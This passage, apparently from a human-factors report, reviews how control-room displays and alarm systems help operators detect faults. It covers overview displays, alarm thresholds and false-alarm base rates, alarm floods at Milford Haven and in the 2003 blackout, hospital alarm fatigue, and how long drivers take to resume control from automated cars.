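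The comparison also reveals the two faults that the octagon didn't show. The flow meters imply a rise of 2 points a minute while the gauge shows no rise, so at least one instrument must be wrong or liquid must be escaping by some other route. A broken outflow meter would cause the same conflict, so the operator still can't tell which instrument to distrust. But they know that the steady reading doesn't prove the level is steady, and they can close the inlet or send somebody to look. The same drawing also reveals a leak that nobody planned for. If both flow meters read 100 litres a minute and the level falls by 1 point a minute, liquid is leaking at 50 litres a minute.

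### What nuclear reviewers look for

An overview display is a single view that shows the condition of a whole system, while other screens show the details. NUREG-0700, which NRC staff use to review control rooms, says an overview display should present the situation "in a concise form that can be recognized at a glance". The section on overview displays doesn't set a time in seconds. Its criteria are not requirements, so reviewers can accept a design that departs from them.

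The guidance is more specific about methods. Important information should be the easiest to see. Related items should be close together to reduce eye movement, and the display should contain as few objects as possible. It should show major changes such as alarms, but also readings that have started to change without reaching an alarm limit, how fast they are changing and what they imply for safety. It should help operators switch between a local problem and the state of the whole plant. A diagram of pipes and equipment may help organize the information, though experienced operators may not learn much from it because they already know how the plant is connected. The designer should leave out the overview if operators have adequate access to the information elsewhere and the overview would distract them.

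It is hard to design a screen that has few objects and still shows early signs of trouble. Braseth and Fernandes (2024), in *Overview Displays for Nuclear Control Rooms*, interviewed 28 nuclear operators who had used a large overview display in a simulator. One of the two versions measured 6 metres by 1.5. Some operators worried about too much detail, while others said the more information the better. They liked trend lines, a half-pie graph that compared flows in and out, and not having to click through menus. Several found the display useful as a fixed reference for the whole crew, including the supervisor at the back of the room. They complained about small text and alarm graphics that didn't stand out enough. These are opinions, mostly from people new to such displays, and the interviews didn't measure whether anybody noticed a fault sooner.

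### Three overview displays compared

Vargas did measure this, with 48 operators from a Sasol refinery in South Africa who averaged 13.6 years of experience. Design teams from three companies had each produced an overview display for a crude oil unit, and 16 operators used each display.

- Calm Water represents the plant as the surface of a lake seen from the side. Normal readings lie on a straight line, and deviations appear as peaks or valleys with yellow or red tags.
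- Heat Map gives each reading a strip that shows its last six minutes, with shades of red for too high and blue for too low.
- Visual Thesaurus uses pictures of traditional gauges, with coloured outlines around those that deviate.

Operators each completed two scored trials of about nine minutes. Whenever a reading changed state, they had to click its button before the reading returned to normal, while also doing an unrelated monitoring task on another screen. The experimenters blanked the screens twice in each trial and asked questions about the state of the plant, much as in SAGAT.

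| | Calm Water | Heat Map | Visual Thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations acknowledged in time | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Average response time | 27 s | 29 s | 38 s |
| Score for monitoring on the other screen | 58% | 44% | 52% |
| Questions answered correctly, first trial | 23% | 41% | 37% |
| Questions answered correctly, second trial | 44% | 39% | 46% |

Calm Water was significantly better than the other two displays at getting deviations acknowledged, and Visual Thesaurus was significantly slower than the other two. Calm Water's advantage may have come from pop-out, since a peak on a flat line is highly conspicuous, but it may also have come from its buttons, which turned bold when their readings deviated. The buttons on the other displays did not, so an operator using Calm Water could have done well by watching only the buttons.

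Vargas thought this unlikely because such operators would have known less about the plant, and the three groups' awareness scores did not differ significantly overall. The first-trial scores weaken that argument. The Calm Water group answered only 23% of the questions correctly, 18 percentage points fewer than the Heat Map group, and chance would not usually produce so large a gap with groups of this size. The Calm Water group understood the least about the plant in that trial, although it noticed the most deviations. It had caught up by the second trial, perhaps because its members had learned to read the display or realized what the questions would be about.

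Other features of the experiment make it hard to say which part of a design helped. Every operator also had the grey diagram on a screen above the experimental display, and the eye tracker failed, so it could not show which one they used. Blue meant "too high" on the grey diagram but "too low" on the Heat Map just below it. This conflict may have hurt the Heat Map, though Visual Thesaurus used blue the same way as the diagram and was no better at getting operators to acknowledge deviations.

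Even with the best display, experienced operators missed about two thirds of the deviations. Vargas blamed the pace, which was equivalent to 160 to 313 deviations an hour. Earlier research had found about 3 abnormal situations an hour in a normal week and 53 an hour during an upset. At a realistic pace, Vargas expected operators to catch 60% to 80%. That estimate relies on an older experiment in which the share of events people caught fell from about 90% to about 30% as the rate rose from 5 to 30 a minute. But the refinery operators faced at most about 5 a minute, the rate at which people in the older experiment caught about 90%. The refinery operators' second task may explain their low scores. In real control rooms, operators would face fewer deviations but would spend hours watching for them, which brings back the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described.

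### Catching up after an interruption

Someone who returns to a screen after doing something else needs to know what has changed. Van der Kleij and colleagues tested a simple aid for this in a simulation of a ship that automatically holds its position with thrusters. On a drilling vessel, losing position can cause a collision or serious damage, and the operator may have little time to take over.

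The researchers trained the 22 participants, all students, until they got at least four of five practice cases right. The participants monitored nine numbers, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. When an alarm sounded, they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel, using written rules they could consult throughout. In half of the scenarios, an unrelated task took them away from the display for the last two minutes before the alarm. In half of the scenarios, an arrow appeared beside any number that had risen or fallen by more than a set amount within five seconds, and it stayed there even if the number then settled. Each participant did three scenarios in each of the four combinations, with or without the unrelated task and with or without arrows.

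Interrupted participants chose correctly 58% of the time without arrows and 78% with them, close to the 80% accuracy of people who had watched without interruption or arrows. There were 66 decisions in each combination, so the arrows led to about 13 more correct decisions among interrupted participants. The arrows also reduced the effort these participants reported, from 79 to 67 on a scale of 0 to 150.

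The gain in speed was much smaller. Interrupted participants took 26.4 seconds to reach a correct decision without arrows and 23.9 seconds with them. This difference was statistically significant only under a more lenient test, which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction of the effect. Uninterrupted participants needed about 15 seconds. An arrow can show a returning operator that the wind has picked up, but the operator must still remember what they were doing and work out whether the wind matters. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that their aid helped participants detect changes but did not help them reorient themselves in this way.

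The arrows did not help people who had been watching all along. They were 70% accurate with arrows and 80% without, a difference small enough to be chance, and some complained that the arrows were distracting. Van der Kleij and colleagues therefore suggested that such aids might be shown only when an operator needs them. The system would then have to detect when the operator has lost track, perhaps from their eye movements. A simpler version would switch the arrows on whenever the operator has been away from the screen for more than, say, a minute, but the experiment didn't test this.

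### Events that nobody planned for

Grey screens, normal ranges and polygons depend on a designer's decision about what counts as normal. During start-up, the tank might properly be 20% full with the outlet closed. An octagon scaled for ordinary running would be distorted throughout start-up, and operators would learn to ignore it. Under NRC guidance, safety displays should suit each mode of a plant, such as start-up, full power and refuelling, and be labelled with that mode. This helps with changes that designers can foresee, but not with a fault that keeps every reading within its normal range, like the slowly clogging outlet whose controller kept opening the valve wider to compensate.

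Ecological displays ought to do better here, since the relation between valve opening and flow changes long before the level does. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested them in a full-scale simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor, with six crews licensed for an identical plant. They compared ecological displays, which covered the turbine side of the plant, with computer versions of the plant's old wall panels and with an improved version that added small trend graphs and some shape graphics. All three conditions used the same alarm displays.

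Each crew went through six scenarios. Written procedures could resolve the problem in only three of them. The researchers scored the 5 to 10 minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it. An expert gave the turbine operators points for actions that specialists had defined beforehand as good performance. The researchers then adjusted the scores statistically for workload.

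The ecological displays had a marked advantage only before the first alarm in events that the procedures did not cover. Otherwise, the differences between displays were negligible. This is good evidence for the main idea, because alarm limits and a list of expected faults help least in that situation. However, the evidence comes from only six turbine operators, and the combination of display, event and phase accounted for 12% of the variation in scores.

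Lau and colleagues had expected the ecological displays to help after the alarm too, because operators still have to solve problems when an event has no procedure, but the displays didn't help then. Perhaps all the operators could tell where to look from the alarms, which were identical for everyone, or perhaps seven hours of training was too little to learn to solve problems with an unfamiliar display.

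Research with large overview displays at the Halden research reactor in Norway, which Braseth and Fernandes summarize, had similarly mixed results. A 2019 study found that the overview improved awareness and performance, reduced workload and narrowed the gap between the better and worse crews. A 2020 study compared planned with unplanned tasks and found acceptable performance on both, with or without the overview, and no clear effect on workload. Neither study found any harm from the display.

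Ecological design reduces, but doesn't eliminate, what designers must foresee. They don't have to imagine every leak, but they must know that mass balance matters and pay for a meter on each flow. If the plant has an overflow pipe without a meter, the display will show liquid as missing whenever liquid flows through that pipe.

### When the reading is wrong

A display is only as accurate as its sensors, and making it easy to read at a glance may make an incorrect measurement more persuasive. At Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, a light indicated that a signal had been sent to close a valve, but the valve was stuck open.

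Under NRC guidance, safety displays should check their data in real time and mark each value as valid, invalid or not validated. Operators should also be able to look up the individual sensor readings. A common way to check the data is to compare sensors that measure the same thing. If three level gauges read 70%, 71% and 60%, the computer can display the middle value, 70%, and flag the third gauge as suspect.

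Comparing each gauge with the middle value fails when sensors share a weakness. Suppose two of the gauges connect to the tank through the same small pipe, and the pipe clogs. They both stay at 60% while the third correctly shows 70%. The middle value is then 60%, so the computer flags the only working gauge. A mass balance is a separate check, because the flow meters don't depend on that pipe. Their readings imply the level has risen by 10 points in five minutes, which agrees with the gauge the computer flagged.

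Sensor errors can affect an ecological display differently because it uses more sensors and draws conclusions from how their readings fit together. If an inflow meter reads 3% too high when the true flow is 100 litres a minute, the display will show an extra 3 litres a minute entering the tank. Designers have to allow for some mismatch before the display treats it as a broken relation. A wide allowance hides small leaks, and a narrow one produces so many false warnings that operators stop believing them.

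### From noticing to understanding

Several of these experiments found that a display improved detection, but an operator who notices a problem sooner may still misdiagnose it. Two results suggest this. In the first trial with Calm Water, the best detectors had the lowest awareness scores. In the reactor simulator, operators who did better before the alarm did no better after it.

There is also evidence that displays can improve diagnosis. Vargas describes a 2002 experiment by Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson on a simulated pasteurization plant, in which people diagnosed faults significantly better with an ecological display than with a conventional one. Some found parts of the ecological display hard to use at first but later came to prefer them. Lau and colleagues mention an earlier test by Jamieson in the petrochemical industry, with professional operators and a full-scale simulator,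 that supported many of the laboratory findings. In the ship simulation, arrows improved interrupted people's decisions as well as their detection, though those people had written rules for how to respond to what they saw.

A display probably improves diagnosis when it shows the relations that the diagnosis depends on. A red tag on the tank level draws the operator's attention, while a leaning line between inflow and outflow also shows that the flows don't match. Neither shows whether a closed valve or debris is blocking the outlet. The difference may not matter at first, since closing the inlet gives the operator more time in either case.

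The 11-second difference in speed between the fastest and slowest overview displays is less than 1% of the 20-minute time budget at the tank, but it would be more than a third of a 30-second budget. In a slow process, whether anybody notices the problem at all matters far more than this difference. An operator who looks at the tank display every ten minutes will notice a sudden blockage five minutes late on average, however well the display is drawn. Control rooms therefore also have alarms, which are meant to get the operator to look.

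## Alarms in experiments and in plant and hospital records

An alarm spares an operator from checking every reading in turn. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, defines an alarm as an indication of a problem that requires the operator to act. By this definition, a message that a pump has started on schedule is not an alarm, even if it flashes and beeps.

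### Setting the threshold

The simplest alarm sounds when a reading crosses a threshold. When the tank's outlet blocks, the level rises from 60% by 2 percentage points a minute, so an alarm at 90% sounds after 15 minutes and leaves 5. For an operator who hasn't noticed the rise already, those 5 minutes are the whole time budget. In the earlier example, it took 13 minutes to stop the flow once the operator had noticed the problem. Allowing half a minute to notice the alarm, the total is 13.5 minutes, so the highest threshold that works is

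100 − (rate of rise × time needed) = 100 − (2 × 13.5) = 73%

If a second pump were already running when the outlet blocked, the tank would gain 4 points a minute. The same formula would give an alarm setting of 46%, which is below the normal level, so no level alarm could give enough warning. Even an alarm that compared inflow with outflow and sounded immediately would leave only 10 minutes, so this tank would need an automatic shutoff.

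Designers can't simply set every threshold low, because readings fluctuate. Suppose a computer checks a healthy tank once a minute, and ripples and sensor noise make the readings follow a bell curve around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Threshold | Time left before overflow | False alarms from a healthy tank |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 17.5 minutes | 69 a day |
| 70% | 15 minutes | 4 a week |
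| 73% | 13.5 minutes | 1 every three months |
| 90% | 5 minutes | practically none |

A delay can also reduce false alarms. If the alarm at 65% required two high readings in a row, the 69 false alarms a day would fall to about 3, but the alarm would sound one minute later. This assumes that each reading varies independently of the last, so slow waves in the tank would make the delay less effective. Designers also use a deadband, a gap between the level that starts an alarm and the level that clears it. An alarm that starts at 73% might clear only below 71%. This prevents chattering, in which an alarm switches on and off repeatedly as the reading wobbles around the threshold.

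Hospital records give an idea of how many alarms a delay can prevent. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of blood oxygen monitoring in a Kenyan newborn unit, counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding each alarm would have left about 72,000. The remaining alarms would have sounded 30 seconds later, which hardly matters for a tank but could matter a great deal for a baby who has stopped breathing.

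When several alarms are active, the operator has to choose which to deal with first. Priorities help only if few alarms are high priority, and the guidance suggests about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. Grouping puts related alarms together, so if a pump fails, the alarms for low flow and low pressure can appear under the one for the pump. Suppression hides alarms that would be useless, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that the operator has switched off. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. Without the time limit, the tank's level alarm could still be hidden when the outlet blocks, after the person who shelved it has gone home.

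### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of normal checks. That sounds excellent. But if there is only one fault in every 1,000 checks, 100,000 checks will include 100 faults and 99,900 normal conditions. The detector will catch 99 of the faults and raise 999 false alarms, so the share of its alarms that are true is

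99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

False alarms outnumber true ones because normal conditions are much more common than faults. Here is how some changes would affect the result, again for 100,000 checks.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Detector errs on 0.1% of normal checks | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |
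| Original detector, faults ten times rarer | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Requiring two detectors to agree works extremely well if they are independent, but two gauges on the same clogged pipe are not. The last row shows a drawback of better maintenance. As a plant has fewer faults, its alarms become less believable, even though nobody has changed them.

Silence, however, is very reliable in this example. The original detector stays silent in 98,902 checks, and a fault is present in only one of them. An operator can sensibly relax when no alarm is sounding, provided the alarm system is working.

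Some hospital systems do worse than 9%. *From perception to response*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors, describes a system that raised an alert only after a vital sign had been outside its limits for at least 14 minutes, long enough for the tank to gain 28 points. Of its 972 alerts, 878 concerned technical problems with the system and 94 concerned the patient. Two reviewers judged 33 of those 94 to be true and 41 false, and could not decide about the rest. So even with this delay, only about 3% of the alerts were confirmed warnings about a patient.

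In earlier studies, 72% to 99% of intensive care alarms called for no action, according to *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*. Some of these alarms are correct, as when a monitor detects a dip in blood oxygen that ends before anyone could treat it. But a nurse who has walked to the bedside has nothing to treat in either case.

### How people respond to alarms they distrust

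James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested this in 1995 by interrupting people's work on another task with alarms, some of which were false. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so if a quarter were true, they answered about a quarter. This is a poor strategy for people who can't tell true alarms from false ones. With the 9% detector, a person who answered 9% of alarms at random would respond to only about 9 of the 99 faults it caught.

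False alarms and missed faults affect people differently. Researchers use "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for carrying on with other work when it is silent. In an experiment that Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley published in 2007, people steered a cursor while an automatic aid monitored gauges. An aid that missed faults mainly reduced reliance, so people spent more time checking the gauges themselves. An aid that gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it hurt overall performance more.

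Wickens and Dixon also combined the results of 20 studies and found that an aid that was right less than about 70% of the time was worse than no aid. This figure does not apply directly to a control room. The detector in the example is right in 99% of its checks, yet 91% of its alarms are false. Few participants would sit through 1,000 uneventful checks, so experimenters usually make faults much more common than they are in real plants, which makes the alarms in their experiments more believable.

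Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined several hundred alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. By contrast, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had experienced a larger number of useless alarms in the previous two hours.

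The effort of checking an alarm may explain the difference. A controller can compare an alert with the radar picture in a few seconds, but a nurse often has to go to another room. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes Berlin units where staff had to spend about 30 seconds putting on protective equipment before they could enter a patient's room and turn off an alarm. A display that lets people verify an alarm at a glance might therefore prevent much of the harm from false alarms, even if it doesn't reduce their number.

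Nurses report more alarm fatigue, the exhaustion and dulled response caused by frequent alarms, when more of their alarms are useless. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, a 2024 survey, the average fatigue score was 27.6 among nurses who said that under 30% of their alarms required no action, and 35.4 among those who said that over 70% did not. The nurses judged both their fatigue and the share of useless alarms themselves, so exhausted nurses may simply have a lower opinion of their alarms. Some people switch the alarms off. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cites a 1989 article by Robert Sorkin suggesting that this happened regularly in locomotives, aircraft and process plants.

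Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz had earlier tested a likelihood alarm, which used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how probable a fault was instead of just sounding or staying silent. Participants busy with a tracking task could use this information to divide their attention better, and it did not necessarily add to their mental load. Two detectors at the tank could provide such an alarm. When both report a fault, the alarm is right 91% of the time, so an urgent sound is justified. When only one does, the alarm is right about once in 1,000 times, and a quiet mark on the screen is enough. A simple alarm triggered by either detector would sound the same in both cases.

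### Where the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes comes from

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than a person can assess them. Industry guidance usually defines a flood as starting when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The best-known guide, EEMUA 191 from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, first appeared in 1999, and its fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 use similar figures. Their targets are an average of about one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, a maximum of ten in any ten minutes, and less than 1% of the time in flood. One percent of the time is still about seven hours a month, and the operator may well need the alarms most during those hours.

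In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) set out the ratings in the first edition of EEMUA 191 and filled two gaps (marked with asterisks) themselves.

| Alarms in 10 minutes | Steady operation | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly too demanding* | Should be manageable |
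| 5 to 10 | Probably too demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with* |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive, and operators will probably abandon the alarm system |

Atkinson (2015) points out in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* that the guide rests largely on a survey of British plants in the 1990s. The IChemE guidance justifies the steady rate by assuming that an operator takes ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading recover. On that assumption, ten alarms would take 100 minutes, so an operator who gets ten in ten minutes can manage only if most of them share a cause or need little attention.

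Better evidence for the upset figure came after the guide. In a 2004 study, Reising and two colleagues coded videos of operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds to deal with. Earlier workload research suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the time, which gives 49 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 61 seconds per alarm, or almost ten alarms in ten minutes.

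Researchers at Louisiana State University then tested different alarm rates on a simulated pipeline. Students responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015) therefore recommends no more than one alarm a minute. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, repeated the test with 25 pipeline and refinery operators, who worked for an hour at each rate. Their response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms in ten minutes.

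According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article by two people involved in the research, these operators needed about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate (15 alarms in ten minutes) and almost 26 seconds at the highest (30 in ten minutes). At 26 seconds each, a person can finish about 23 alarms in ten minutes, so a backlog builds up at 30. The operators let low-priority alarms wait so that they could deal with the more important ones. They were about twice as fast as the students at 20 alarms in ten minutes, but the two groups did about equally well at ten.

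The limit of ten therefore looks cautious for an experienced operator with nothing else to do. Operators also have to talk to colleagues, adjust the process and find out what is wrong, which may be why those in the videos took about twice as long per alarm. None of these figures shows that an operator who keeps up with the alarms understands the plant. An operator could answer 20 alarms correctly, one at a time, without realizing that one blocked outlet caused them all.

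### Alarm rates in plants and intensive care units

| Setting | Average alarms in 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| British plants, 1990s | About 5 |
| 37 refinery and petrochemical consoles, about 2001–2003 | 2.3 per console |
| Australian gas plant, 1998 | 2.1 to 2.8 |
| Two standard intensive care units in Berlin, 2020–2021 | 0.8 per bed |
| Two COVID-19 intensive care units in Berlin, 2020–2021 | 1.1 per bed |
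| Newborn unit in Kenya, audible alarms only | 1.5 per baby (median) |

Reising and Montgomery studied 37 consoles belonging to members of an industry consortium, mostly in North America. About a third met the target of less than one alarm in ten minutes. But 24 of the 37 had more than 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once, and only two never had more than 20. The companies acknowledged that their better consoles were overrepresented. These records are more than 20 years old, so today's plants may be better or worse.

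Daily averages can hide much higher alarm rates during incidents, as they did at the Australian plant. Explosions there killed two people in September 1998 and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, reports that the control room received 300 to 400 alarms a day, which operators routinely ignored. The 37 consoles averaged about 330 a day, so the plant's daily count was ordinary. During one incident, however, its operators got 8,500 alarms at a rate of 12 a minute.

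In hospitals, whether the alarm rate is manageable depends on how many patients' alarms a nurse has to deal with. Each bed in the standard Berlin units produced about 122 alarms a day. A nurse with two patients would get 1.7 in ten minutes, which EEMUA would call manageable, but one responding to all 20 beds in a full unit would get 17. The COVID-19 units had about 151 alarms per bed a day, and their staff reported more alarm fatigue. The true numbers were higher in both kinds of unit, because Wunderlich and colleagues had to leave out ventilator alarms, and the logs did not include alarms from dialysis machines or infusion pumps.

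### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The central fault resembled the one at the tank. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. The vessel overfilled, and the excess eventually reached a flare system that could not hold it.

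In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. At 49 seconds per alarm, the pair would have needed almost two hours to deal with them all. Each alarm drew attention to a particular reading, but the operators needed to compare what was entering a vessel with what was leaving it. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes that the control room graphics did not provide the necessary overviews. The operators also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

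HSE called for plants to limit alarms to the number an operator can monitor and to distinguish the critical ones from the rest. It also warned against making a plant's ultimate safety depend on an operator's response to an alarm. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that a later survey for HSE concluded that the refinery's alarm problems were widespread in industry and preventable.

### No alarms before the 2003 blackout

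On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces much of the trouble to the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The utility's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and nothing signalled the failure. The rest of the control system went on collecting mostly accurate data, so the operators could have found any problem by searching through their screens, but they didn't know they needed to.

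The computer running the alarms failed at 14:41. A backup took over with the alarm program still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally updated every one to three seconds then took up to 59 seconds. The paper charts on the wall kept scrolling, but their pens stayed at the last valid reading and drew flat lines. A flat line looks like a stable system at a glance, and there is no sign that any operator noticed the problem.

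At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and failed, each failure adding to the load on the remaining lines. Technicians had restarted the main computer at 15:08 and believed that everything was working. They didn't check with the operators, who first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42. The blackout began to spread about 24 minutes later.

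The regional coordinator, which was supposed to monitor several utilities, did receive alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment, but its staff missed them. Each alarm identified a circuit breaker, and the operator had to look up which line the breaker belonged to. FirstEnergy's own operators had no map board or projection of the network to show which lines were out of service. Like the refinery operators, they had the relevant data somewhere in the system but no display that combined it.

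NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American Electric Reliability Council, holds the operators partly responsible because they failed to recognize that no new alarms were arriving. Whether that is fair depends on how unusual the silence was. If alarms arrive at random at an average of one every ten minutes, the chance of getting none for *t* minutes is

P = e<sup>−t/10</sup>

If alarms occur at random and average six an hour, the chance of a silence occurring naturally is 5% for half an hour and 0.25% for an hour, so an operator would have good reason to be suspicious. But if alarms average only one an hour, a silence of 90 minutes has a 22% chance of occurring naturally. The better a company is at eliminating unnecessary alarms, the less an operator can infer from silence. A system with few alarms therefore needs a regular test signal and a separate warning if the signal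 stops, an example of what Bainbridge called "alarms on alarms". FirstEnergy's alarm system had no such warning.

### Whether fewer alarms lead to better results

It is fairly easy to reduce the number of alarms, but much harder to show that people then detect more problems or that fewer accidents happen. In a project reported in 2014, Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms by 89% by changing heart monitor settings, with no reported harm to patients.

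The pipeline experiments are direct evidence that reducing the alarm rate speeds up responses, but only when the rate is above about ten alarms in ten minutes for students, and a higher threshold for professionals. Cutting the rate from five to one made no difference to response times. It might still help over a long shift or when the operator has other work, but the experiments tested neither condition.

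In hospitals, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) measured how nurses responded to alarms before and after they received a manual on them. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. The gain is useful, but more than half of the responses were still ineffective, and better responses do not necessarily make patients healthier.

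The most encouraging patient outcomes come from a surgical ward at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire, which Andreas Taenzer and colleagues described in 2010. The ward began monitoring every patient's blood oxygen continuously, but set the alarm at 80%, well below the usual limit of around 90%, and added a delay before it sounded. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 patients discharged, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. The ward had previously relied on occasional checks, so the improvement may be due to the continuous monitoring and not to the small number of alarms, but it does show that a system with few alarms can still detect serious problems.

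Operators also disagree about which alarms they need, which makes it harder to choose which ones to remove. Atkinson had 13 operators go through the same simulated upset and classify each of its 28 alarms. All 13 agreed that one alarm required action. For another, five said they had to act, three said they had to check something, four only noted it and one called it a nuisance. Their agreement scored 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance. Operators' complaints are a good way to find chattering alarms, but a company that deletes every alarm some operator dislikes may delete one that another operator depends on.

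Safety calculations also depend on how reliably operators respond to alarms. HSE's *Control systems* says engineers typically assume that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or at best one time in 100 with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Atkinson complains that companies often claim the one-in-ten figure without real justification. Claiming it for the tank would cut the calculated risk of an overflow to a tenth. But if the alarm is set at 90%, the operator has 5 minutes for a job that takes 13.5 and will fail almost every time.

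## Driving experiments on how fast people regain control

The tank operator has minutes to respond to an alarm, but a driver who receives a takeover request often has less than ten seconds, during which the car may travel 200 metres. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on what drivers do in those seconds, nearly all in simulators.

### From the request to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at about 100 km/h (28 metres a second) while the driver plays a game on a tablet. The car detects a crash ahead and beeps. The driver looks up, takes hold of the wheel, checks the mirrors and steers or brakes, but takes a while longer to drive steadily again.

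| Stage | Typical time after the request | Distance travelled by then |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes leave the tablet | 0.5 s | 14 m |
| Hands reach the wheel | 1.5 s | 42 m |
| Mirror check | About 3 s | 84 m |
| First deliberate steering or braking | 2 to 3 s | 56 to 84 m |
| Stable control | Up to 20 to 40 s | 560 to 1,120 m |

The times for eyes, hands and mirrors are averages from a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) describes this experiment and the research on stable control. Gold's drivers first steered or braked after 2.1 seconds on average when they had 5 seconds before a collision, and after 2.9 seconds when they had 7. With 5 seconds, the typical driver therefore acted before the usual time for a mirror check, and drivers braked and steered more abruptly.

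Researchers disagree about when takeover time ends. Some measure it to the moment the driver's hands touch the wheel. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer the first conscious input, which usually means turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They note that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready barely changes between situations, perhaps because it is close to a reflex. Touching the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver has assessed the traffic.

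### An average of 2.72 seconds

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, long enough for a car at 28 metres a second to travel about 76 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The highest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

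The figure of 2.72 seconds is the average of a skewed distribution, so it shouldn't be treated as the time any given driver needs. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. Takeover times can't fall below zero, but they have almost no upper limit when a driver has fallen asleep. The slow drivers have little effect on the average, yet they are the most likely to crash.

A rough calculation shows how much the skew matters. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was about 12% higher than the median. If individual drivers' takeover times follow a log-normal curve, a common skewed shape, with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, their standard deviation is about 1.4 seconds. The last column shows what a designer would expect if they assumed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation.

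| Time since the request | Distance at 28 m/s | Drivers who have not yet acted, skewed curve | Drivers who have not yet acted, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 76 m | 40% | 50% |
| 5 s | 140 m | 7% | 5% |
| 7 s | 196 m | 1 in 70 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 s | 280 m | 1 in 600 | Practically none |

The two curves nearly agree at 5 seconds but differ enormously at 10. Starting to act isn't enough either, because the car still has to stop or change lanes. Hard braking from 28 metres a second, at 8 metres per second squared, takes another 49 metres. If the obstacle is 196 metres away when the request sounds, a driver who only brakes must start within

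(196 − 49) / 28 = 5.25 seconds

On the skewed curve, about 5% of drivers would start too late.

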